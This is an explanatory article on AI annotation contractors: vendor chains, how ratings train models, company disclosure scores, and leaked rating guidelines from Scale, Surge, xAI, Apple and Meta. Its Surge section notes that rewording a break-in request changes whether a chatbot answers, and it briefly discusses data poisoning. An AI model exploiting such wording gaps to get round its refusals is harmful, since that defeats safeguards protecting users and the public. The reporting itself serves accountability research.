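# Annotation contractors as a source of information about AI company practices

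## Who annotation contractors are and what they see

Annotation contractors rate, label, write or review data for an AI company's systems but are not on its staff. They compare chatbot answers, mark cyclists in street photographs, transcribe speech and decide which posts break a platform's rules. Some are employed by outsourcing companies, while others are self-employed and pick up tasks online. AI companies publish little about this work, but contractors read instructions, model outputs and sometimes other people's private conversations, and part of what they learn reaches journalists, researchers and courts.

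### From client to worker

Annotation work involves at least three parties. The client, usually an AI company, orders the work. A vendor recruits and pays the workers, who do the tasks and may never communicate with anyone at the client. Silva's study for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, identifies at least 30 vendors behind Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, 18 of which appear to work for Amazon. The real number is probably higher, because Silva relied on press reports, union statements and company publications.

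More than one company can stand between an annotation contractor and the AI company whose products they work on. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by the Japanese group Hitachi, has workers in the United States who grade and correct the output of Google's AI products, including the Gemini assistant. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) put the number of raters, contractors who score or compare a model's answers, at about 1,400 under the Google contract. Many of them do not work for GlobalLogic directly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey and interview study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found at least seven staffing firms that supply GlobalLogic with workers. A person who grades Gemini's answers may therefore be employed by a staffing agency and managed by GlobalLogic, with Google as the client. Google told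 Fraizer that the raters are Hitachi's employees and that Hitachi is responsible for their working conditions.

Workers on gig platforms have no office. Appen advertises tasks online, and people in many countries sign up and are paid by the task. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen and earned a small fee for each one. The boundary between platforms and outsourcing firms is blurry, and Silva lists Appen among the outsourcing firms. For workers, the main difference is who gives the orders. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, note that outsourcing firms use human managers where platforms use algorithms. An office worker can ask a supervisor what a project is for, even if the answer is unhelpful, while a platform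 worker has a task page and perhaps an unofficial chat group.

Pidoux and colleagues worked with a union of African content moderators to map 17 large firms across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Most of these firms serve North American and European clients. The best known is Sama, a San Francisco company whose Kenyan employees sorted disturbing text for OpenAI and moderated Facebook posts for Meta.

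Nobody has a reliable count of the whole workforce. AWU-CWA and TechEquity put the number of people behind the large general-purpose models at "likely tens of thousands" and say that public data do not permit an exact figure. Shannon Wait, a union organiser, gave Fraizer an estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers at Google's seven to ten contractors. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a Verge feature. Amazon advertises more than 500,000 contractors on Mechanical Turk, the task marketplace it opened in 2005. These figures cannot be added together, because Amazon's covers everyone available, Mercor's covers only people active in a given week, and the same person can have accounts with several vendors. They also go out of date quickly. GlobalLogic had 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about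 1,400 by May, and that September it dismissed almost 250 more workers, as AFP reported.

### What the work consists of

In a comparison task, the rater sees a prompt and two answers side by side, consults the project's written instructions, and marks which answer is better. On some projects, raters also give separate scores for qualities such as accuracy or tone. The format is older than chatbots and is also used to rate search results. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google at the vendor Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Google runs one search through two versions of its algorithm and shows raters both sets of results to rank.

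Rewriting takes longer. The worker corrects a model's answer or replaces it with the one the model should have given. Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher whom GlobalLogic hired in 2023, spent much of the day grading and rewriting answers. He also drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products.

Other contractors write the prompts. Some imitate ordinary users, while others do red-teaming, which means writing provocative prompts to test whether a model will produce false, biased or toxic answers. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote a plausible user request, then an ideal reply, then a detailed checklist of what made the reply ideal. Each set took hours to write, and reviewers checked it afterward.

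Labelling is the oldest of these jobs. In an example from WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, a worker marks the lamppost or bicycle in a street photograph so that a self-driving car's software learns to recognise such objects. Workers also transcribe speech, and UCLA Anderson Review explains that speech recognition in assistants such as Amazon's Alexa learns from the recordings paired with their transcripts. Sometimes workers have to supply the raw material too. Dias found a Telus project called "Spoofy Doo" that paid Egyptians to film imitation security-camera footage, and another that required ten photographs and ten short videos of participants' identity documents.

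A content moderator reviews posts or model outputs one at a time and picks the company rule each one breaks, if any. Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, does similar work for AI training, on a project that teaches Google's systems to filter out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. Platforms also train automatic detection systems on ordinary moderators' past decisions.

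### How a rating changes a model

Raters' choices affect a chatbot indirectly. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company collects a large number of comparisons and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers so that the ones raters preferred tend to score higher. In the standard version, the gap between two scores corresponds to the probability that a rater would choose the higher-scoring answer, which is 50 per cent for a gap of zero and about 73 per cent for a gap of one point. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A rule in the project instructions can therefore influence millions of replies that no rater ever read, which is why outsiders are so interested in the instructions.

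The company uses rewritten answers more directly, by training the model to reproduce them, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. It uses labels on images and audio similarly, adjusting the software until its output matches the label.

Models improved quickly at programming partly because they could practise against automatic tests of whether their code ran. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write checklists of what good work in their field contains. A grading model can then check any number of new answers against the list, and the result serves as the reward.

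A company can also use ratings to evaluate a model rather than train it. It may show raters answers from an old and a new version, without saying which is which, and count how often they prefer the new one's. It may also hold back a set of human labels from training and check how often the model's outputs match them. The results might help the company decide whether to release a version to the public. The rater's page can look identical whether the ratings are for training or evaluation, so a contractor who describes a task accurately may still be wrong about its use.

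### On the screen and off it

Project instructions are usually the most informative material a contractor receives, because they describe what the client wants in enough detail for an outsider to apply it. Sample outputs are the next most informative, and may include answers from a model not yet released to the public.

Contractors see user data on only some projects. The Verge feature follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya, whose second Mercor job was to judge conversations between a chatbot and what seemed to be real users. Many appeared to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. Katya scored how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Contractors may also see a time limit or a quota (the Brazilians on Appen had to get through 40 posts an hour), and they see messages from supervisors and colleagues. Mercor put Katya into a Slack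 channel with hundreds of others. GlobalLogic held all-hands meetings online and for a long time encouraged its remote staff to talk on its social channels.

Contractors often aren't told the client's name. Katya's managers said only "the client", and platforms commonly give projects a nickname. Mercor's project for Meta was called "Musen" and had about 5,000 labellers at its peak, according to Futurism. Contractors may also not know what their work is for. Dias recounts a February 2026 investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that found gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the United States military. Appen was among the suppliers of a secret unit called Big Safari. This secrecy is uneven, however. GlobalLogic's raters, for example, know that they work on Google products.

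Even contractors who know who the client is rarely see what happens after they submit a task. The client keeps the trained model, the internal test results and the discussion about whether to release the model in-house. A rater can report that the instructions penalised a certain kind of answer, but would have to use the finished model, like any other user, to find out whether it gives fewer such answers.

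The information that vendors do handle is still sensitive enough for clients to guard it from each other. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, a large vendor that also worked for Google. Google soon cut ties with the vendor, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy, priorities and data. Silva cites reports that Google's account was worth 150 million dollars, around a fifth of Scale AI's income.

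### How information gets out

Leaks are the most direct way for contractors' information to get out. A worker passes on instructions, screenshots or a recording. One such recording was of a GlobalLogic meeting in which a manager discouraged talk about money and days off. Fraizer's magazine, *The Nation*, reviewed the audio.

Interviews reveal things that no document contains, such as how people apply an ambiguous rule. Because the training materials are confidential and non-disclosure agreements cover the work, Dias reached Appen's workers by contacting them individually and joining the groups where they help each other with tasks.

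Reporters can get some material without a leaker. If a vendor keeps its instructions in an online document that anyone with the link can open, a reporter who comes across the link can read them.

Surveys and worker-led research combine the partial views of many workers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Pidoux and colleagues collected 81 questionnaires. Five of the eight authors are members of the African moderators' union who had worked for Sama or for Majorel, another outsourcing firm. Both studies recruited people largely through unions, worker networks or social media, so they are better at showing that a practice exists than at estimating how common it is.

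A subject access request is a demand, under data protection law, for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about the person asking. A contractor can use one to ask a vendor for task logs and accuracy scores.

Court and agency filings put claims and documents on an official record that the public may be able to read in part. Kenyan moderators have sued Meta, and after GlobalLogic fired Levario, he filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency for labour disputes.

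### Specialists and AI raters

In 2025 and 2026, vendors began to recruit professionals in large numbers because clients wanted checklists and model answers that only someone in the field can write. Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment site that matched foreign engineers with technology companies, and switched to supplying experts when AI developers kept asking for them. By April 2026 it was placing tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists coders, investment bankers, legal experts and journalists among the recruits of Mercor and its competitors. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering some lawyers 400 dollars an hour by October. Vendors still use generalists,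 and the people in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, who earned a median of 15 dollars an hour, were doing much the same work as before.

Meanwhile AI has taken over part of the judging. The clearest figures concern content moderation at Meta. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would enforce its content rules over the next few years, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would cut back on vendors such as Accenture. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, describes the 90 per cent plan more narrowly, as giving AI over 90 per cent of the review workload for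 specific content formats by the end of the year. That figure does not establish how many people will lose their jobs.

Several Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the change had been a "mess", according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said that some teams were half their former size and that the systems missed nuance, especially outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 per cent more violations. Both accounts could be true, since an average across all content can hide poor results in smaller languages.

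No comparable figure is public for chatbot answers, but the technique is well established. In 2022, Anthropic described using a model, guided by a short list of written principles, to make the comparisons about harmful content that human raters used to make.

These changes affect who knows what. A lawyer who writes checklists for contract review learns in detail what a client counts as good legal work, and so perhaps what product it is planning. The same lawyer may see no user conversations and none of the client's rules on violence or politics. Projects can also end quickly. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she joined and then cancelled it. In moderation, outside workers now see fewer posts. When a company gives its rules to an AI grader as a prompt, nobody at a vendor needs to read them, and knowledge of how the rules work in practice shifts towards the company's own staff.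 The Guardian's account of Meta's problems, for example, came from employees.

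## What AI companies publish about human data work

AI companies publish some information about the people who rate and write their training data, usually a sentence or two in a longer document. These sentences are the baseline for judging what a contractor discloses, since a leaked rule adds little if the company has already published it. They appear in behaviour policies, which set out how a model should act, and in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. Since 2026 they have also appeared in the training-data summaries that European and Californian law require. A yearly academic index measures how much companies disclose overall.

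### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, on 100 indicators worth one point each. Each indicator is a question with a written standard for a sufficient answer and an example of one. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 89 per cent of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or add information. Points are awarded for disclosure regardless of the conduct disclosed, so a company that pays badly and publishes the figures scores the same as one that pays well and publishes them.

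*A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores 13 companies on transparency. Seven of them, including Google and OpenAI, wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, from material the companies had published. News reports don't count as evidence, so a leak cannot raise a company's score, and the scores mostly reflect official disclosure.

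Three indicators concern data that people make for a model:

- **Sources.** The company names its five largest sources of new human-made data, such as a vendor or an in-house team.
- **Instructions.** The company publishes the instructions it gives those sources. If a vendor manages the workers, the client's instructions to the vendor are enough.
- **Labour practices.** The company gives the workers' pay, any country where at least a quarter of them are, and the protections they have.

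A company that gets full marks for disclosing its instructions could still leave out a good deal, because a vendor may rewrite the client's rules before workers see them. A company can also earn the labour point by declaring that it doesn't know how the workers are treated.

Google and OpenAI scored zero on all three indicators. OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" for each one in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero on all 12 indicators about acquiring data, which include these three. Meta got no point for instructions, so at least six of the 13 companies got no point for disclosing the instructions they give data workers.

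IBM earned all three points, and its overall score of 95 is the highest in the index's history, but it earned the points without disclosing how anyone was instructed or paid. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* records IBM's statement that it had acquired no new human-made data, which made the questions about instructions and pay inapplicable. IBM also listed "Scale" among four firms from which it licenses data. If this is the vendor Scale AI, people may well have labelled that data, but the three indicators cover only data acquired specifically for building the model. AI21 Labs missed one of the 12 data-acquisition points, so it must have earned at least two of the three on human data.

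### Why the average fell

The average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. The score fell partly because the researchers rewrote the test. Fifty-five of the 2025 indicators are new, and only nine are unchanged. Several are stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for listing "text generation" as a capability, but now has to name the abilities it specifically trained for.

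The set of companies also changed. Four were new to the index, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 points. Companies also cooperated less. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 per cent. Companies that write their own reports often reveal information nobody could have found elsewhere. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as much on average, although those companies may simply be more secretive.

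Nine companies appear in both years, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while IBM and Writer gained. These comparisons mix old and new indicators, so the most convincing evidence of a retreat is information that a company once disclosed and later withheld. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta published a version of its instructions for creating data in the 2023 technical paper for its Llama 2 model. It released no technical report for Llama 4, and Wan and colleagues list the instructions among the things it stopped disclosing.

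The index has included questions about labour from the start. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) cites wages for data labour as a typical question from the 2023 edition. That edition had separate indicators for wages, workers' locations and labour protections, which the 2025 edition combines into one. A company that publishes wages but no locations would have earned a point in 2023 but earns none in 2025, so labour scores from different years are hard to compare. Companies released new information about human labour in 2024, but some of it consisted of statements that they used no human labour.

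The December 2025 edition is the latest on the index's website. Wan and colleagues published the same paper in a journal the following year, so a 2026 citation also refers to this edition.

### Behaviour policies and system cards

Companies are much more open about how a model should behave than about how they obtain its training data. The index's four behaviour indicators cover what the model may and may not do, how it should respond, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts), and whether users can see its intermediate reasoning. On average, companies earned 67 per cent of the points for these indicators and 31 per cent of those for data acquisition. The table converts Wan and colleagues' percentages for each company into points.

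| Company | Acquiring data (of 12) | Model behaviour (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 4 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 |
| Google | 4 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 2 |
| Amazon | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 3 |

OpenAI's behaviour policy, the Model Spec, is probably the closest public equivalent to project instructions. The first version, from May 2024, contained rules, default behaviours and worked examples of better and worse answers. OpenAI wrote that it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and data labellers, and that parts of it came from material it had already used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The public can therefore read what OpenAI wants from a good answer, but not how raters turn those principles into scores. For example,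 a rater may have to choose between a correct answer that lectures the user and a friendly one with a small mistake, and the project instructions have to specify which scores higher and by how much.

Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. When Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, it explained that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data and rank possible answers. Anthropic also uses human raters, but the constitution is not a manual for them, so leaked rating rules could agree with it, add detail or conflict with it.

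System cards are mostly about test results. In the Claude 4 card, from May 2025, Anthropic included a short passage saying that it engages crowd workers through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model with adversarial prompts. It wrote that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards, but it named no platform and gave no wage. OpenAI's card for o3, which Stanford CRFM quotes, has only a clause stating that the training data included information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The clause leaves open whether these trainers are staff or contractors and how many there are.

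### Training-data laws

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. Penalties for breaking the Act's rules on these models were due to start on 2 August 2026. The form has separate sections for public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, web crawling, user data and AI-generated data. It has no section for data that people make to order, which companies can describe under "other sources".

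OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), dated three days before that deadline, has two sentences on human data work. They say that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve its models on many kinds of task, and that OpenAI had worked with "experienced professionals" to represent real knowledge work. This confirms that vendors supply training data and that professionals make some of it, which fits what is known of Mercor's recruitment. The summary doesn't name the vendors or give the number of workers, their countries, their pay or their instructions. Its disclosures about training data also apply to all later releases in GPT-5.2's life cycle, so the same two sentences may have to cover several versions.

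Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists "human-preference data" among the material used in the later stages of training. Under other sources, it mentions datasets that Google acquires or generates in the course of business, "or directly from its workforce". Since Google regards GlobalLogic's raters as Hitachi's employees, their ratings might count as data it acquires rather than data from its workforce. The summary doesn't show whether the raters contributed at all.

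Wan and colleagues expected the European summaries to raise scores in future editions. They may be right about data in general, but neither of these two summaries would meet any of the index's three indicators on human data work, because neither names a source, includes instructions or describes labour conditions.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. It must include where the datasets came from, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. For labelled data, the developer must describe the types of labels, which could reveal, for instance, that a dataset has labels for toxicity. A developer can comply without disclosing who applied the labels, what counted as toxic or what the work paid.

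### The case for keeping instructions secret

Companies most often cite trade secrecy to justify withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects its competitive position. xAI made a similar argument when it sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. The argument has some merit for project instructions, because a competitor who obtained an expert's checklist could order the same data from another vendor. Google's break with Scale AI suggests that companies take this risk seriously.

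Google relies more on security, arguing in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* that granular reporting of training data gives attackers "a roadmap" for reconstructing or manipulating it. The worry is data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples so that a model learns a hidden fault. This is a reasonable concern for data scraped from the web, because anyone can put up a web page. To poison contractors' data, an attacker would have to get hired, bribe someone already hired, or break into the vendor's systems. Naming the vendor would make that easier, so the argument applies to disclosing data sources, but it applies less to disclosing general rating rules. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed enough about their defences against model theft to earn a point, so a company can evidently describe sensitive work without revealing the details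 an attacker needs.

Another argument against publishing rater guidelines is that users would exploit them. Someone who knew exactly where raters draw the line between an acceptable chemistry question and a dangerous one could word a request to fall just inside it. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic already publish the general rules in their behaviour policies. Google has also published its full guidelines for search raters since 2015, even though a whole industry works to push websites up the rankings. The comparison is imperfect, because a bad search result usually does less harm than instructions for a weapon. The risk of exploitation is a reason to withhold the precise thresholds for dangerous subjects, and perhaps the hidden test questions that vendors use to check raters, but not the rules on tone, length or how to weigh a factual error.

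OpenAI and Meta have both shown that a developer can publish substantial parts of its labelling instructions. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, included excerpts from the instructions and described the roughly 40 contractors who did the work. The commercial stakes were much smaller then, and a company could fairly say that today's instructions are worth more to a rival.

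IBM is a poor test of these arguments because a company that reports no new human data has no instructions to protect. But it does illustrate another likely cause of silence, weak demand for disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models. Business customers take on some of a model's risks and may insist on knowing what it was trained on, while people choosing a chatbot rarely ask who rated its answers.

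Pay is the hardest omission to defend, because an hourly rate is of little use to someone trying to poison a dataset and competitors can already see what vendors offer in job advertisements. In response to the index's questions about pay, locations and protections, Google gave no figures and cited general sourcing guidelines, under which all workers should earn more than the local living wage. It answered the question about instructions similarly, citing a guideline that workers should receive verified instructions.

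## What leaked instructions show about model training

Some of the instructions that AI companies withhold have become public because workers passed them to reporters or vendors left them in online files that anyone could open. Rules for Facebook and Google's search engine leaked in the same way years before ChatGPT, and both companies later published their rules.

In February 2012 the website Gawker published a manual for moderators of Facebook posts. It came from Amine Derkaoui, a Moroccan who had done the work through the freelance platform oDesk for about a dollar an hour. Moderators had to remove photographs of breastfeeding if a nipple showed, but could leave up images of crushed heads if no insides were visible. In May 2017 the Guardian reported on more than 100 of Facebook's internal manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts. Moderators had to delete "Someone shoot Trump" because heads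 of state were a protected category, but could leave up many vaguer threats.

Facebook published its internal enforcement guidelines in April 2018, during the Cambridge Analytica scandal over users' data. It said publication would help users understand where it drew the line and let outsiders suggest improvements. Neither reason concerned the leaks. The leaks may have made publication easier, since some of the most embarrassing examples were already public, but the order of events doesn't establish a cause. Google's guidelines for search raters also leaked several times before the company released a shortened version in 2013 and the full text in 2015.

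### Rating answers outside one's field

In December 2024 GlobalLogic told the raters working on Gemini that Google had changed its rule on skipping prompts. Until then, raters had to skip a prompt if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge it, for example in coding or mathematics. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes the new rule, under which raters should "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know.

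TechCrunch first reported, after seeing internal correspondence, that contractors rating responses from Google's Gemini could no longer skip prompts because they lacked the expertise. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background, who could previously skip a niche question about cardiology. According to TechTwisted's *Google Contractors Required to Rate Gemini AI Responses Beyond Their Expertise*, raters could still skip a prompt only if it was incomplete or had harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected in an internal message that the point of skipping had been to give the task "to someone better".

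Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help it measure, in aggregate, how well its systems work. Most people can judge style, but the reply doesn't resolve the concern about accuracy. Under Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Gemini should avoid medical information that conflicts with the scientific or medical consensus. A rater who doesn't know the consensus can't tell whether an answer conflicts with it. The new rule doesn't contradict the published policy, but it could make it harder for Google to check whether Gemini follows that policy. If Google ignores the accuracy scores that raters flag in their notes and keeps their style scores, it loses little. Its reply didn't explain how it uses the notes.

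Google's fact-checking standards hadn't been especially strict before. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes earlier guidelines, seen by Bloomberg, for rating Gemini's predecessor, Bard. Raters could grade some answers using what they already knew or a quick web search, and the guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

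The 2024 rule seems to have lasted. In September 2025 the Guardian published an investigation by Varsha Bansal, which Casilli (2025) reprinted in full in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that he had recently had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics, subjects in which he had "no knowledge".

### Files that vendors left open

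In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI was managing its clients' projects in public Google Docs. Its reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). At least seven were confidential manuals for Google. They described Bard's faults, such as difficulty with complex questions, and how contractors should address them. Scale had tried to disguise its clients, but some files still had Google's branding. Meta's files included labelled audio clips and standards for how expressive a chatbot's speech should be. The files on Elon Musk's xAI described at least ten projects, including "Project Xylophone", a set of 700 prompts meant to improve a chatbot's conversation on a wide range of subjects.

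None of the three clients commented. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly. The manuals are the kind of material the Foundation Model Transparency Index asks companies to publish.

The files have two weaknesses as evidence. Anyone with the link could edit some of them, so an outsider could have changed the wording, although tampering across dozens of documents is unlikely. Some were also old. Google renamed Bard in February 2024, so the manuals that use that name probably describe training from more than a year before the leak.

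A month later a reporter found a more detailed document from another vendor, Surge AI. The company has worked for Google and OpenAI and recruits workers through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes 83 pages of "Updated Safety Guidance", last edited on 16 July 2024 and open to anyone with the link. Most of the changes loosened the rules. In the introduction, Surge told workers that chatbots could now do "MORE than we allowed them to do before", and that they might be overthinking if they marked an answer unsafe but personally found it fine.

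Many of the rulings in the document depend on how the user words a request. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but can give a general answer to "how do people break into office buildings?" It can describe how manufacturers make guns but not give instructions for printing one. It should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda but can tell a joke about gay people if it isn't insulting. The document prohibits all medical advice and instructs workers to prefer a disclaimer that sends the user to a professional.

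Surge also told workers to mark claims that AI will take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labour at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that this showed a "techno-solutionist" way of thinking. A more mundane explanation is that workers were filling in a form about dangerous answers, and a chatbot that predicts an AI takeover doesn't give anyone the means to cause harm. The rule doesn't show what Surge or its clients think about the risk of a takeover.

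Surge took the document down after Inc. asked about it, and replied that it was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". But someone had edited it only a year earlier, and the introduction is addressed to people marking answers. Surge may have been reusing an old text, but the claim that it was only for research is hard to believe. A bigger problem is that the reported passages don't name a client, so outsiders can't match the rules to a particular chatbot.

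Even when outsiders know who the client is, the vendor may have written the rules itself. In 2025 reporters found a Surge spreadsheet of websites that contractors could and couldn't use in their work on Anthropic's models. The approved sites included Harvard University and the New England Journal of Medicine, and the banned sites included The New York Times and Reddit. In beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, Anthropic says that Surge created the list without its involvement and that it had been "unaware of its existence until today". Surge declined to comment on that claim. If Anthropic's account is true, Surge was deciding which sources could inform Claude's training without Anthropic's knowledge, and the list shouldn't be treated as Anthropic's policy towards those publishers.

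### Political instructions at xAI and Apple

Two leaks in 2025 concerned politics more than safety. In February, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described a training document that new raters at xAI had to read. Business Insider reviewed internal documents and interviewed seven current and former employees, whose identities it confirmed. xAI employs the raters directly and calls them tutors. The training document lists ten principles, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge", and instructs tutors to look out for "woke ideology". xAI's chatbot, Grok, was to avoid topics such as racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism unless a user raised them.

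These principles are general enough to fit almost any chatbot, so the worked examples are more informative. When a user asked whether people can be racist against white people, Grok answered yes and then explained that racism is often systemic. xAI marked this as "a violation of our principles", because the word "however" had weakened what should have been "a hard yes". Another answer failed because it listed the government's measures at the US border without mentioning the government's critics. But many other companies would presumably also have accepted one answer that xAI marked as "a shining example". It described the one-drop rule, which counted anyone with any African ancestry as Black, as antiquated and overly simplistic.

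Four workers thought that the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI didn't respond to Business Insider. The company has said publicly that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject, and Musk has promised a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Unlike those slogans, the examples show which answers xAI considered evasive. They may matter beyond the tutors because, as CBS News points out, AI systems as well as human reviewers can use such manuals to evaluate a chatbot's answers.

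The other political case involved Apple. Politico compared two sets of guidelines for about 200 annotation contractors at the vendor TransPerfect in Barcelona, one in use from 2024 to early 2025 and one that Apple issued in March 2025. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the newer set no longer had sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan to a list of "sensitive" topics that already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights. It also had more detail on how to deal with questions about Donald Trump, but the model's expected behaviour towards him was the same.

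Apple called claims that it had changed its approach or policy "completely false" and pointed to its published Responsible AI Principles. TransPerfect said it had received more than 70 updates over the previous year and that none had changed any policy. Neither company denied the specific edits. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* rejected Politico's suggestion that Apple was trying to please Trump. Comparing the two versions of the guidelines shows that the text changed and roughly when, but not why, and the listing of a topic as sensitive doesn't show what answer Apple wanted. The published principles are too general to help, since either version could be consistent with them.

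### Meta's rules for conversations with children

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Global News, which carried the report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, said the rules allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

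The standards also banned hate speech, but made an exception that let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could invent a story about a living member of the British royal family having a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the story was untrue. It could create pictures of adults being punched or kicked, but not of death or gore. The standards said that acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so they set the minimum that Meta would tolerate. This makes the rules on children harder to excuse, because even a minimum standard should have prohibited what those rules allowed.

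Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, which few companies do after a leak. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children erroneous and "inconsistent with our policies", and said that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone said that the company hadn't revised other passages Reuters had raised, and Meta declined to provide the new version. Reuters didn't say who had supplied the document, so the source may not have been a contractor.

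The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) reports Meta's announcement at the end of August that its chatbots would no longer discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. Business Insider then obtained the updated guidelines that contractors were using to test the chatbot. According to Fox News' *Leaked Meta documents show how AI chatbots handle child exploitation*, the guidelines banned sexual roleplay with any character under 18 but allowed discussion of child exploitation for education or prevention. Stone said that these rules reflected Meta's policy. Meta hadn't published the revised rules, so outsiders learned from this further leak that the correction had reached contractors. The guidelines don't show whether the chatbots always obeyed them, and Stone had admitted in August that enforcement was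 inconsistent.

### OpenAI's projects in 2026

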